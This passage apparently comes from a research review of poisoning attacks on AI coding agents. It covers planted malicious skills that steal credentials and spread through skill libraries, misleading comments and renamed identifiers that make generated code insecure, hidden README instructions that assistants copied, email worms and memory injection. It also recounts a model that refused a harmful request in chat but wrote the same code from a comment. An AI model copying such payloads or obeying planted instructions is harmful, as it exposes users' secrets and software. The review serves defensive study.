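|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small-2 | 66.7% / 46.7% | 50.0% / 18.4% | 56.2% / 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.0% / 20.0% | 26.3% / 5.3% | 34.4% / 9.4% |
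| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.7% / 46.7% | 65.8% / 34.2% | 50.0% / 31.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.7% / 6.7% | 36.8% / 0.0% | 28.1% / 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 53.3% / 20.0% | 50.0% / 5.3% | 40.6% / 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% / 60.0% | 55.3% / 26.3% | 50.0% / 31.2% |

The highest rate was Qwen's on the pytest tasks, where it copied planted code in 13 of 15 cases (86.7%). Over all 85 tasks, the models' rates ranged from 35.3% to 63.5%, 12 to 27 percentage points higher than in the general attack. The increase was statistically significant for every model except Gemma.

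Better retrieval explains only part of the increase. A planted skill reached the prompt for 84% to 100% of the tasks in each group, up from 78.4%. Qwen also copied more often when a planted skill was in the prompt. It copied on 63.5% of all 85 tasks, so its copying rate on prompts with a planted skill was at least 63.5%, compared with 47% in the general attack. Either the more relevant name and description encouraged copying, or Qwen would have copied more on these tasks anyway.

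Wu and colleagues measured the general attack on the 153 original tasks and the targeted attack on a different set of 85, so their success rates are not directly comparable. The general attack succeeded with DeepSeek on 84% of tasks from the pytest project, while the targeted attack succeeded on 66.7% of the pytest fixture tasks. This does not show that targeting made the attack less effective, but it does suggest that pytest tasks were already highly vulnerable to the general attack. Running both versions on the same 85 tasks would show how much the new names and descriptions added.

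Targeting also depends on the attacker using the same vocabulary as the task writers. In SWE-bench Pro, requests about configuration files often name the relevant parts of Python, and the targeted attack on DeepSeek reached 46.4% on 112 such tasks, compared with 24.6% for the general attack. Requests involving regular expressions tend to describe a business problem without mentioning Python's regular-expression tools, and the targeted attack reached only 28.9% on those 38 tasks.

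### What the control scores mean

The control scores are surprisingly high for skills with nothing harmful in them. DeepSeek scored 60.0% on the pytest tasks without the banner or payload and 66.7% with them, a difference of one task out of 15. In the main experiment, the control scores were lower, ranging from 0.7% for GPT-OSS to 13.7% for DeepSeek, and the attack scored 18 to 32 percentage points higher.

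Wu and colleagues describe what they counted in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one part of the appendix, they say that a copy had to match the banner's comment, decorators or registration code, but the control skills had no banner. In another part, they call the control score the "benign-copy rate" and describe it as the copying of harmless helper functions.

If the second description is right, a high control score is neither surprising nor worrying, because an agent that has just read several pytest tools will probably reuse some of their code when it writes another. But the attack score would then measure the copying of a banner, and the control score the copying of an ordinary function. Subtracting the control score from the attack score would show roughly how much the banner increased copying of any kind. It would understate the harm, because none of the copies in the control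 run contained a payload.

The other possibility is that the matching method sometimes counted ordinary code as the banner. That could easily happen with pytest, since programmers normally create a fixture by adding a decorator to a function. Some of the copies counted in the attack would then be false positives too.

The record of what the copied skills did largely rules out this concern for the main experiment. Wu and colleagues ran everything in a closed environment with fake passwords and a stand-in for the attacker's server, which logged every contact. With DeepSeek, they counted copies on 64 tasks, and the payload contacted the server on 62. Ordinary code mistaken for a banner would not have contacted the server. The gap was also only a few points for the other models, but it was wider in the test with the simpler Python banner, where the researchers counted 61 copies and the payload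 ran on 49 tasks.

In the targeted attack, the 86.7% is less certain than the 41.8% because it comes from only 15 tasks. Qwen's control score on the same tasks was 46.7%, or seven tasks. The difference of six tasks is statistically significant, but the group is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The configuration tasks provide stronger evidence, since there were 38 of them and all six models scored significantly higher with the banner and payload than without.

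The 11.1% for skills with a payload and no banner is also uncertain. Some or all of the 17 copies may have been harmless functions that the agent reused without the payload. These skills had no comment, decorator or registration code for the matching method to find, and their score is slightly below the 13.7% for skills with no payload at all. Wu and colleagues cite the 11.1% as proof that DeepSeek will copy malicious code without any wrapping, but the paper does not report how often the payload ran in this version, which would settle the question.

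## Can comments and names alone change what the model writes?

Comments and names have no effect when a program runs, but retrievers and models process them along with the code. In the poisoned logging function, an attacker could use them to make the function match more requests, to claim that the code is safe, or to instruct the model to leave out a length check. Names can also affect the generated code without containing any claim or instruction.

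### Helping the retriever

Retrievers depend heavily on text that never runs. *SACL* (2025) removed comments and docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function) from programs and replaced function and variable names with placeholders such as "func_0". The programs still did the same job, but the experiment showed that retrievers and re-rankers had relied more on the removed text than on what the code does. An attacker can therefore improve a poisoned item's rank without changing its payload, as Wu and colleagues did by rewriting only the names and descriptions of their planted skills.

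Gadey and colleagues hoped for the same benefit from their false safety comments, but their experiment hardly tested it. The attack could only succeed if the function reached the prompt, and it succeeded for 77 of the 85 functions without the comments. The comments can therefore have brought at most eight more functions into the prompt. A harder test would use vaguer requests that ask for secure code.

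### False claims of safety

The comments were also meant to make the model less likely to treat the code as unsafe. For example, a function that opened any file a user named came with a false statement that it validated all file paths.

Code Llama wrote the chosen weakness in 79 programs when the vulnerable examples included the comments, 77 when they did not, and 25 when the examples were harmless. Taken at face value, these counts mean that the vulnerable code led to 52 more programs with the weakness and the comments led to two more.

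Both of those programs contained SQL injection, so its count rose from seven cases out of ten to nine. A change that small could easily be noise. When the researchers reworded the requests and kept the comments, the counts for three weaknesses each changed by one program.

The comments also could have made little difference, because Code Llama reproduced every planted case of eight of the ten weaknesses without them. Only SQL injection and unsafe deserialization had any failures, and deserialization stayed at five cases out of ten with or without the comments. Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder would have been better models to test, because each failed to reproduce the weakness in 17 programs even with the comments, but the researchers ran the comparison only on Code Llama. The result shows that the vulnerable code was enough on its own for that model, but it doesn't rule out that falsely reassuring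 comments can have an effect in other cases.

Comments seemed to matter more in the agent experiments by Wu and colleagues, where adding the header comment to a bare payload doubled the number of copies. The two results are compatible because the payloads related differently to the task. A logging function has to write the message somehow, so a model that follows the poisoned version will write the unbounded call as part of the job. A tool that runs tests works without code that steals passwords, so a model adapting the tool to a new task can drop that code. The header comment supplies a reason to keep it by presenting it as a required part of the file, whereas a claim that the logging function is safe supplies no comparable reason to change the output.

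False reassurance may have more effect when it concerns the code that the model is about to write. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) studied a malicious editor plug-in that adds a short comment just above the line the model has to complete. A search program repeatedly altered the comment and kept the versions that led to the most insecure code. One starting comment suggested that the user's input had already been cleaned, so that the model would not clean it.

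Jenko and colleagues found that adding comments raised the share of insecure completions by about 50 percentage points across 16 types of weakness, and most of the code still worked. The targets included GitHub Copilot and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Comments developed on two small open models raised the insecure share for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 22% to 55% and 59%, and comments developed on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct itself raised it to 73%. The team judged the code with the scanner CodeQL, which was 98% accurate in a manual check.

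This is good evidence that a comment alone can make generated code insecure, but weaker evidence that a plain false claim can. Most of the final comments were mixtures of words, code and symbols that people could not easily interpret, and other starting points usually worked better than false reassurance. The plug-in put its comment in every prompt, right next to the gap. A comment in a poisoned example reaches the prompt only if the example is retrieved, and it sits next to the example's own code.

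### Comments that give instructions

*Hidden in the Comments* tested how often models follow an insecure instruction already in the code. The researchers wrote 700 short, unfinished pieces of Python web applications, each with a comment describing the missing code. Following the comment would create one of ten types of weakness. For example, one comment asked for code that runs any system command a user enters. For comparison, the researchers used 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions in the same prompt format.

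Ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters wrote one program for each task. When the instructions were insecure, 77.4% to 92.3% of the programs had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for ordinary tasks. Five automatic checks together identified the weaknesses. One of them looked for patterns that might overlap with the instructions, but without that check the rates for insecure instructions were still about 46% to 79%.

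Training models to follow instructions did not cause this behaviour. The four base models, which had only learned to continue text, averaged 86.5%, and the six instruction-tuned models averaged 84.5%. Three of the tuned models were tested alongside their base versions, and each scored 3 to 8 points lower. Model size made no clear difference. A model with 3 billion parameters had the highest rate, and the largest model, with 13 billion, had one of the lowest.

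The gap between the two sets of tasks exaggerates the effect of the instructions, because user input in the web applications always reached an operation where it could do harm, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a weakness. The paper acknowledges this and says that a cleaner test would change the instruction and keep the surrounding code the same.

The prompt also told the model to complete every part of the code marked with such a comment, so the user had in effect ordered it to obey the comment. The model had little other information about what to write. In a poisoning attack, the comment would be in a retrieved file and the developer would have asked for something else. The paper therefore describes its results as a measure of compliance and does not estimate how often a complete attack, from planting the comment to getting the code into use, would succeed.

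The paper includes one example from a much larger model. In July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to write code that lets user input set administrator rights, but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. A single example cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that a model's refusals in conversation may be a poor predictor of what it will do when completing code.

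These results look very different from those of Qu and colleagues, who found that Claude Code followed none of 1,070 plain instructions in skill documentation. Either the models or the set-up could explain the difference. Qu and colleagues tested whether the agent would carry out a harmful action while doing a routine job for the user. *Hidden in the Comments* tested whether much smaller models would write weak code when the user had told them to follow the comments.

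*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) compared instructions and examples directly on four older models, but its figures contradict one another, so it is not reliable evidence that instructions work better than examples. It reports average success rates of 55% for direct instructions, 31% for vulnerable examples and 18% for subtle hints, such as describing the code as a quick prototype. For the model CodeT5+, the overall vulnerability rate under attack is 22.7%, but the results average 20% by type of attack and about 12% by type of weakness. These numbers should agree, because the researchers divided their trials equally. The results for the other three models have similar conflicts.

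### Changing names without changing behaviour

Štorek and colleagues changed only the names in the surrounding code, without adding instructions or false claims. They demonstrated their attack, XOXO, on Copilot, as described earlier, and also tested it on eight models. In these tests, each prompt contained a programming problem and three solved problems chosen at random from the same collection. The attack renamed functions, variables and parameters in the solved problems without changing how the code worked.

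The attack searches for harmful names by measuring how confident the model is in its answer:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid c,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *c* is the code in the prompt, *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p* is the probability the model gave each token *yₜ*, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.9, α would be about −0.11. If the model were less sure and every token had a probability of 0.5, α would be about −0.69. The search tries individual renamings and then combines those that lowered confidence most, because Štorek and colleagues found that combining two such changes usually lowers it further. It stops when the model gives a bad answer or the search reaches its limit. Claude's token probabilities were not available, so the researchers tried only one renaming at a time on it.

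The table shows how often the search succeeded on problems the model had originally solved. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems, success meant the new program failed at least one test. On CWEval, a set of security tasks, success meant the new program worked but failed a security test.

| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Weaknesses, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92% | 98% | 40% |
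| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 41% | 50% |
| Codestral 22B | 79% | 99% | 63% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 91% | 99.9% | 67% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 86% | 96% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99.9% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76% | 85% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 51% | 75% | 28% |

Some of the bugs were easy to miss. On 49% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model wrote a faulty program that still passed more than 90% of the tests. In one case, Claude's program gave a wrong answer only when its input was a list with one item.

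The security results come from too few tasks to rank the models. Before the attack, the models' success rates on CWEval were all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the set had 25 tasks. Claude solved 40% of them securely and GPT-4.1 solved 48%, so their attack rates probably represent four out of ten tasks and six out of twelve.

The high rates also depend on the attack's long search, which averaged 4,690 queries per task for Claude and 4,144 for GPT-4.1 on the security tasks. The results show that a harmful set of names often exists, but not that an ordinary renaming is likely to be harmful. The models were prompted to follow the naming and style of the surrounding code and to reuse its functions where possible, which may have made them more sensitive to names.

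Chance could explain some of the successes too. The researchers turned off random variation where they could, but Claude's answers can still differ slightly between identical requests, so a search with thousands of attempts may find a failure that the new name did not cause. When they turned randomness up for Qwen 32B, the success rate on HumanEval+ rose from 51% to 99.6%. They conclude that the model became more vulnerable, but at that setting it would sometimes fail even on the original prompt. The paper does not report the right control, which would be to send the unchanged prompt the same number of times. The results for the open models run without randomness are more convincing, because only the names changed.

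### Why a reviewer would find nothing malicious

In the Copilot demonstration, the attacker removed one word from a variable's name. To a reviewer, the change would look like routine tidying. The program behaves as before, so its tests still pass, and the change contains no weakness, payload or instruction for a scanner to detect.

The flaw in the assistant's code is often just a missing check. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 had to put a user's text into a web response header, which carries information about a page. Its code originally rejected text with line breaks, which an attacker can use to insert extra headers. After the researchers renamed one function in the surrounding code, the model left out that check. In another example, Claude's code no longer made a username safe to display on a web page, which created a cross-site scripting weakness.

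The surrounding code contained neither weakness. In the GPT-4.1 example, the renamed function made its own text safe before displaying it. The models therefore did not copy a bad pattern, and removing vulnerable code from the project would not have prevented the attack.

Some of the new names would look strange, though. The function in the GPT-4.1 example wrote a welcome message, and the search gave it a name about configured targets. Štorek and colleagues measured how natural their changes were by counting the names they changed (between one and about three and a half on average) and by comparing the edited code with the original. Neither measure shows whether the new names make sense. A careful reviewer might reject such a name as confusing but would have no reason to suspect an attack.

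The researchers surveyed seven assistants by intercepting the traffic between the assistants and their models, and the results suggest how far a harmful name could reach. The assistant Continue automatically drew only on the file the developer was editing. GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine also drew on other files in the project, and Copilot and Cody drew on other projects as well.

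The researchers have limited evidence on defences. Copilot's existing filter for insecure suggestions did not stop the demonstration. The researchers also tried training models on examples of the attack, but only with three small models that classify code as defective or not. After this training, the attack still succeeded 87% to 99.9% of the time, and only one of the three models had become more resistant. Because these models do not write programs, the test is weak evidence of whether similar training would protect a large code generator.

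Replacing all names with placeholders would block this attack more directly, but the researchers expect it to make the generated code much worse, because models use names to infer the code's purpose. The findings in *SACL* suggest that replacing names would also make relevant code harder to retrieve.

### What matters for copying and for correctness

When the weakness is part of the requested job, as in the logging function, whether a model copies the payload depends mainly on the code itself. Comments matter more when the payload is separate from that job and the model could easily leave it out. Names and descriptions help get an example into the prompt, but none of these studies shows that a particular name then makes a model more likely to copy the payload. Names can, however, make the generated code incorrect or insecure when there is nothing harmful to copy.

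Results differ on whether a comment's position matters. Jenko and colleagues tried seven positions on a small model, and placing the comment directly above the gap gave the best results when both insecure code and working code were counted. *Hidden in the Comments* moved the instruction to the top, middle or bottom of the file and found no significant difference, with rates between 70% and 87%. That test used only 30 tasks per position on each of two models, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

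The results may disagree because the prompt in *Hidden in the Comments* told the model to act on marked comments wherever they were, whereas the plug-in's comment had to influence the next line without such an instruction. Neither study tested comments in retrieved files. These would also lack an instruction in the prompt and would usually be further from the new code, which should make them less effective than the plug-in's comment.

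## Can copied code keep spreading after the original is removed?

Deleting a poisoned example does not delete the code that an agent has already modelled on it. If the agent saves that code as a skill, it can retrieve the skill in a later task and may copy the payload into a new skill. This loop needs the attacker's original only to start. Wu and colleagues tested whether their EVOMAL attack could continue without the original, and found that it did with some models but stopped almost at once with others.

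### Five rounds of replacement

The experiment started with the same tasks and library as the single-round test (153 tasks, 232 ordinary skills and eight planted ones), but the agent went through the tasks repeatedly. After each pass, the researchers replaced a random half of the ordinary skills with a random selection of the agent's new ones. If the agent had written too few, they made up the difference with harmless skills. After five rounds of replacement, only about seven of the original ordinary skills would be left.

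Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the planted skills stayed in the library throughout, as if the attacker kept republishing them. In the other, they withdrew all eight after the first pass, as a marketplace might when it discovers malware.

With the planted skills still present, the self-poisoning rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 34.6% to 66.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro levelled off at about 53%, and the other four models stayed close to their single-round rates. These results alone do not show that the copies were spreading, because the agent could still copy the planted skills.

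Withdrawing the planted skills directly tests whether copied code keeps spreading without them. The table gives each model's self-poisoning rate before the withdrawal and five rounds later. Most of these percentages are calculated from the paper's copying rates and ratios.

| Model | Before withdrawal | Five rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 34.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.8% | 29.4% |
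| Devstral-Small-2 | 40.5% | 37.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 24.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.3% | 0.7% |

Qwen3 ended two tasks higher than it did with the planted skills present, so by then the originals made no noticeable difference. Gemma's rise of seven tasks could easily be chance. With the same library and tasks, DeepSeek's rate was 41.8% in the main experiment and 35.3% in the first pass here, so differences of a few points mean little. But chance cannot explain why Gemma and Devstral still copied the banner on about a third of tasks with no planted skills left.

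The rates measure how often banners were copied, so they do not show whether the payload still worked after several rounds of copying. In DeepSeek's single-round test, nearly every copied payload also ran.

### Why DeepSeek's copies died out

DeepSeek copied planted skills more often than any other model in the single-round test, yet its copies fell from 54 to one after the planted skills were withdrawn. This happened because the retriever did not put one of DeepSeek's own malicious skills into a prompt in any of its 765 chances over the next five rounds. It never retrieved MiniMax's own malicious skills either, but it retrieved those of the other four models between 287 and 741 times each.

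When copies did reach the prompt, the models copied them at least as often as they copied the planted skills. Qwen3 copied its own malicious skills 63% of the time, compared with 44% for the planted ones.

Wu and colleagues explain that DeepSeek wrote narrow skills for particular tasks, while Qwen3 and Gemma wrote general helpers that matched many tasks. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the tasks were the same each time and a skill written for one task should match that task well. When the researchers added DeepSeek's malicious skills to the original library one at a time, the retriever returned each skill for 12 tasks on average. They think other skills displaced the copies from the results in the full library, but they have not tested which ones did. A count of exactly zero for two models could also come from a technical fault, such as an error in indexing those models'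 skills.

### Replacing the library faster or slower

In tests with DeepSeek, Wu and colleagues also varied the share of the library they replaced each round. At 25%, the self-poisoning rate fell back to its single-round level. At 50%, it levelled off at about 53%, and at 75% it reached 60.1% and was still rising in the last round. They conclude that faster replacement can make the poisoning sustain itself when it would otherwise fade.

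The test does not support that conclusion. The planted skills must have stayed in the library, because the result at 50% matches the version in which they stayed, and DeepSeek's rate collapsed when they were removed. They may have faced less competition as ordinary skills disappeared. In the single-round tests, DeepSeek also reached 60.1% when the library had only 64 ordinary skills. Repeating the comparison without the planted skills, and with a model such as Qwen3, would show whether the replacement rate affects how the copies themselves spread.

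### When each copy produces more than one new copy

To explain the differences between models, Wu and colleagues use a branching process, a type of model that epidemiologists use to study whether an infection spreads or dies out. Each malicious skill in the library counts as one infected individual. The expected number of new malicious skills that it produces in the next round is:

$$\rho=c\,q\,\phi$$

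Here *q* is the number of tasks per round for which the retriever returns the skill, *c* is the probability that the model copies it when it does, and *φ* is the share of newly written skills that enter the library. If there are *Z*₀ malicious skills at the start, the expected number is *Z*₀*ρ* after one round and *Z*₀*ρ*² after two. After *t* rounds it is:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_t]=Z_0\,\rho^{\,t}$$

The number therefore grows if *ρ* is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Suppose a library has 40 malicious skills, and each reaches the prompt for four tasks per round. The model copies the malicious code in half of those cases, and three-quarters of the new skills enter the library. Then *ρ* = 0.5 × 4 × 0.75 = 1.5, and the expected number rises from 40 to 60, then to 90 and 135. If each skill matched only one task, *ρ* would be 0.375, and the expected number would fall from 40 to 15, then to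 about 6 and 2. The copying rate is the same in both cases, so a high copying rate alone is not enough to keep the attack going.

When *ρ* is below one, the chance that any copy survives is at most the expected number remaining. In the second case that is 40 × 0.375⁵, or about 0.3, after five rounds. When *ρ* is above one, the copies can still die out through bad luck early on. Suppose that each malicious skill produces no copies with probability ¼ and two copies with probability ¾, which again averages 1.5. The probability *s* that all the descendants of one skill eventually die out satisfies:

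$$s=\tfrac14+\tfrac34\,s^2$$

The smaller solution, *s* = ⅓, is the chance that the line from one starting skill dies out. With ten independent starting skills, the chance that every line dies out is (⅓)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. An attacker who gets several copies into the library is therefore much less likely to fail by chance than one who gets in a single copy.

### What the branching model leaves out

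Wu and colleagues estimated *ρ* for each model from the first pass and compared it with the average growth in the self-poisoning rate over the next five rounds.

| Model | *c* | *q* | *φ* | Predicted *ρ* | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.44 | 18.3 | 0.91 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 0.52 | 16.7 | 0.76 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45 | 12.3 | 1.00 | 5.51 | 0.46 |
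| Gemma 4 31B | 0.32 | 18.5 | 0.76 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.31 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.20 | 6.5 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.87 |

The formula predicted growth for all six models, but the rate rose for only two, and one of those rises may have been due to chance. The predictions were 1.5 to 12 times too high and ranked DeepSeek and Devstral incorrectly relative to the other models.

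Part of the mismatch comes from comparing a predicted growth factor of 7.33 with growth in a rate that cannot exceed 100%. Qwen3's self-poisoning rate started at 34.6%, so it could grow by a factor of at most 1.24 per round over five rounds.

The larger problem is that Wu and colleagues measured *q* by adding each malicious skill to the original library on its own, but in the experiment the copies competed for retrieval with one another and with the other skills. The prompts have room for 765 retrieved skills per round, five for each of 153 tasks. About 48 of Qwen3's copies would have entered the library after the first pass, and at 18.3 retrievals each they would have needed about 880 places. The formula also counts two new copies when two malicious skills appear in the same prompt, although the agent writes only one skill.

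The formula leaves out survival too. In the experiment, half of the malicious skills already in the library stayed there for another round, in addition to any new copies. With a share *r* replaced each round, the expected growth is closer to:

$$1-r+c\,q\,\phi$$

At *r* = 0.5, the number of malicious skills grows when each one produces more than 0.5 new copies per round. With 0.6 new copies per skill, the formula used by Wu and colleagues predicts decline, but the number would grow by 10% each round. Correcting the formula makes its predictions even higher, so competition must have reduced retrieval more than the original comparison suggests. The model is useful for showing that spread needs both copying and retrieval, but it can't yet predict which agents are at risk.

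### How far a real library resembles the simulation

Few operators would replace half of a library at random. *Voyager*-style skill libraries, the kind that EVOMAL imitates, normally keep growing, so old ordinary skills would still compete with the copies. The experiment also repeated the same tasks, which should have helped the copies spread, and the agent could not run existing skills. An agent that reuses skills would write fewer new ones, though running a malicious skill would still trigger its payload.

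Some real systems do steadily replace the skills they store. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a library with a size limit. Once it was full, removals roughly balanced additions for a time, but the system made room by removing skills that had not proved useful and rarely removed one for being harmful. Another system, described in the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), regularly pruned and merged its skills. Without this maintenance, its library grew to 4.5 times the size and the measured use of its skills fell from 0.71 to 0.08. Copied code in an unmaintained library might therefore stay for a long time but seldom reach a prompt.

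Commercial libraries can be more selective. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a service that turns records of an agent's past tasks into written procedures. Each new procedure must be based on at least one success that a tool, a person or an outside system has confirmed. The service also scans it for private data and for instructions that came from tool output. Confirmed failures lower a procedure's search rank, and a maintenance job can retire unused procedures.

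Checks like these would probably slow the spread, because in the simulation new skills entered the library by chance alone. But a test of usefulness would not reliably catch EVOMAL's copies, since the tools still work normally. The scans might catch the banner's comment, but nobody appears to have tested this service against the attack.

The basic loop is realistic even if the replacement scheme is not. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents built on leading models created and reused insecure tools even when no attacker had planted them. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, running MiniMax-M2.7 with an add-on that learns skills, carried an unsafe practice into a new session as a saved skill. Wu and colleagues' results are best read as evidence that copies can remain after the original is gone, not as an estimate of how fast copies would spread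 in a company's library.

### Cleaning up after the copies

Deleting the skills that the attacker submitted does not clean the library once an agent has written its own versions of them. The agent gives its copies new names, and a list of all the planted names matched none of the 275 copies from the six single-round tests. Searching for the banner's text or the payload's code can find close copies but may miss reworded ones.

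A more dependable method is to record which skills are in the prompt whenever the agent writes a new one. The operator can then trace every skill that might descend from a planted one, though many of these will be harmless. In DeepSeek's single-round test, deleting every possible descendant would have thrown away the work from 56 tasks on which the agent had not copied a planted skill, and the number of possible descendants would grow with each generation. Restoring a backup from before the attack is simpler, but it loses every skill written since.

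*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem starting one step earlier. The attacker plants a false record of a past task, and the agent's software turns it into a skill. In 10 of 25 test tasks, the agent selected a skill that automatic checks judged harmful. After the researchers deleted the original records, it still did so in 8, which they report as 80% persistence. The deletion did not change the skill library, so the small drop probably reflects random variation in which skills the model selected. The researchers tested only one model and did not carry out the harmful actions.

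Zep Agent Skills can handle this case because each procedure cites the records that support it. According to Chalef and colleagues, deleting a record immediately makes every procedure that cites it unavailable. Removing a malicious skill and everything modelled on it would also require links from each skill to the tasks that used it, and from those tasks to the skills they produced.

Tracing sources also worked better than inspecting content in a study of agent memory. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean up a poisoned memory store. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while scanning the content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. The same developers built both the method and the benchmark, and the poison consisted of plausible false statements rather than code.

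With EVOMAL, however, the apparent source of each copy is the agent itself, which the system normally trusts. *MemLineage* (2026) deals with this by keeping an untrusted label on anything derived from untrusted material, even after a model has rewritten and stored it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that operators can only clean up the descendants they have found. It recommends reporting which ones they repaired and which they could not reach.

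Deleting files does not undo what the payload has already done. If the payload sent passwords or access keys to the attacker, the company has to replace them. The company should also check its projects for code that the agent wrote from a malicious skill, because removing the skill from the library does not remove those copies.

### Spreading through messages and memories

Before self-spreading code appeared, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced Morris II, an email that spreads between AI email assistants. The assistants store incoming mail and retrieve some of it when they write new messages. The malicious email contains instructions for the model to collect private information and to repeat those instructions in full in its reply, which carries them into the recipient's mailbox.

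In a laboratory test with mailboxes of 101 emails, the attack worked in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The assistant retrieved 20 emails each time, about a fifth of the mailbox, whereas EVOMAL had to get into the top five out of 240 skills. Cohen and colleagues also passed the email along chains of 20 mailboxes, assuming that the assistant always retrieved it. The email copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh step, but only 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. Later work, such as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), spread attacks between different agent systems through files that the agents save and reread.

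MINJA, an attack on agent memory, is closer to EVOMAL because the agent writes the malicious record itself. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false note that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter notes, until the agent imitates its earlier records and looks up patient B without any note. When another user later asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve these records and do the same.

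Across three types of agent running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's requests led the agent to produce the false reasoning, as did 76.8% of later requests from victims. Ordinary records could dilute the attack, as ordinary skills do in a library. On one set of medical records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100. Dong and colleagues measured the effect on later answers but not whether those answers produced a growing number of malicious records, so their results don't show the kind of spread that Wu and colleagues found with Qwen3.

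Malicious code can run without a model, for example when a developer copies a tool containing it into another program, whereas malicious text in an email or memory has an effect only when a model reads it and acts on it. Code is more fragile than text in one respect, because a copy that leaves out a necessary function may not run.

Copying is also harder to recognise as an attack when the copied text is code. Cohen and colleagues detect their worm by checking whether a model's output repeats too much of its input. In their main test, this check flagged every malicious email and 1.5% of harmless ones. It would probably raise many more false alarms on a coding agent, which is supposed to reuse the code it retrieves.

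## Which coding tools are exposed, and has this happened in practice?

In demonstrations, researchers have made several popular coding assistants copy planted material. Attackers have put a lot of malware into public skill stores, but the known campaigns rely on a person or an agent running the malicious item, not on a model copying it. No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm that a model copied a planted example into software that people then used.

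### A licence notice that assistants copied

In September 2025, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a piece of text could spread through the files a coding assistant writes. In *Prompts Gone Viral*, Yeung (2025) hid a notice in a template project's README, the file that introduces a project to its users, using a comment that disappears when the README is displayed as a formatted page. The notice looked like a software licence and required the assistant to copy it into every file the assistant created or edited. It also required an extra line of code at the start of every Python file. In this test, that line only contacted a HiddenLayer web address.

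Yeung asked the code editor Cursor to create a project from the template. Cursor added the extra line to the code and wrote a new README containing the hidden notice, so the next assistant to read the new project could pick up the notice too. Three other assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the notice into new files.

This attack works mainly by giving the model instructions. The licence notice contains an order to copy it and is formatted like a user's request. Yeung thinks it also helped that coding assistants treat software licences as important. The comment in EVOMAL's banner uses a similar pretext, but in that attack the model also had a working tool to imitate, whereas the licence notice contains no useful code.

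The demonstration shows that the attack was possible on four products in 2025, but not how often it would work, because Yeung reports no success rates. Yeung also does not name the models behind the assistants. He acknowledges that some assistants show the hidden comment to the user, and that changes to many files at once are easy to notice if a developer reviews them. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

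### EVOMAL on two real products

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on mini-SWE-agent, a lightweight research agent, then repeated the attack on two unmodified products, the open-source coding agent OpenHands and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both products used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code also ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 153 tasks, the eight planted skills and the payload stayed the same.

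The paper's text calls the copying rates comparable to those of the original agent, where DeepSeek copied planted code on 41.8% of tasks. It does not discuss Sonnet's rate separately. When the researchers aimed the planted skills at pytest tasks, the copying rate reached 60% in all three agents. A defensive instruction in the system prompt cut the rate to at most 0.7% in each agent, or about one task in 153.

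The 60% is weak evidence that the banner worked, because it only equals DeepSeek's control score on those tasks in the original agent. In the paper's main results, the targeted attack scored one task higher in that agent, so the 60% may come from a separate run. The general attack provides stronger evidence, because its control score was much lower.

The experiment also left out parts of normal use. Wu and colleagues chose the five skills for each prompt in advance and gave every agent the same ones, so they did not test whether either product would find a planted skill on its own. They turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, which might have let a user stop the payload. Their definition of a skill also excludes the instruction files that Claude Code calls skills.

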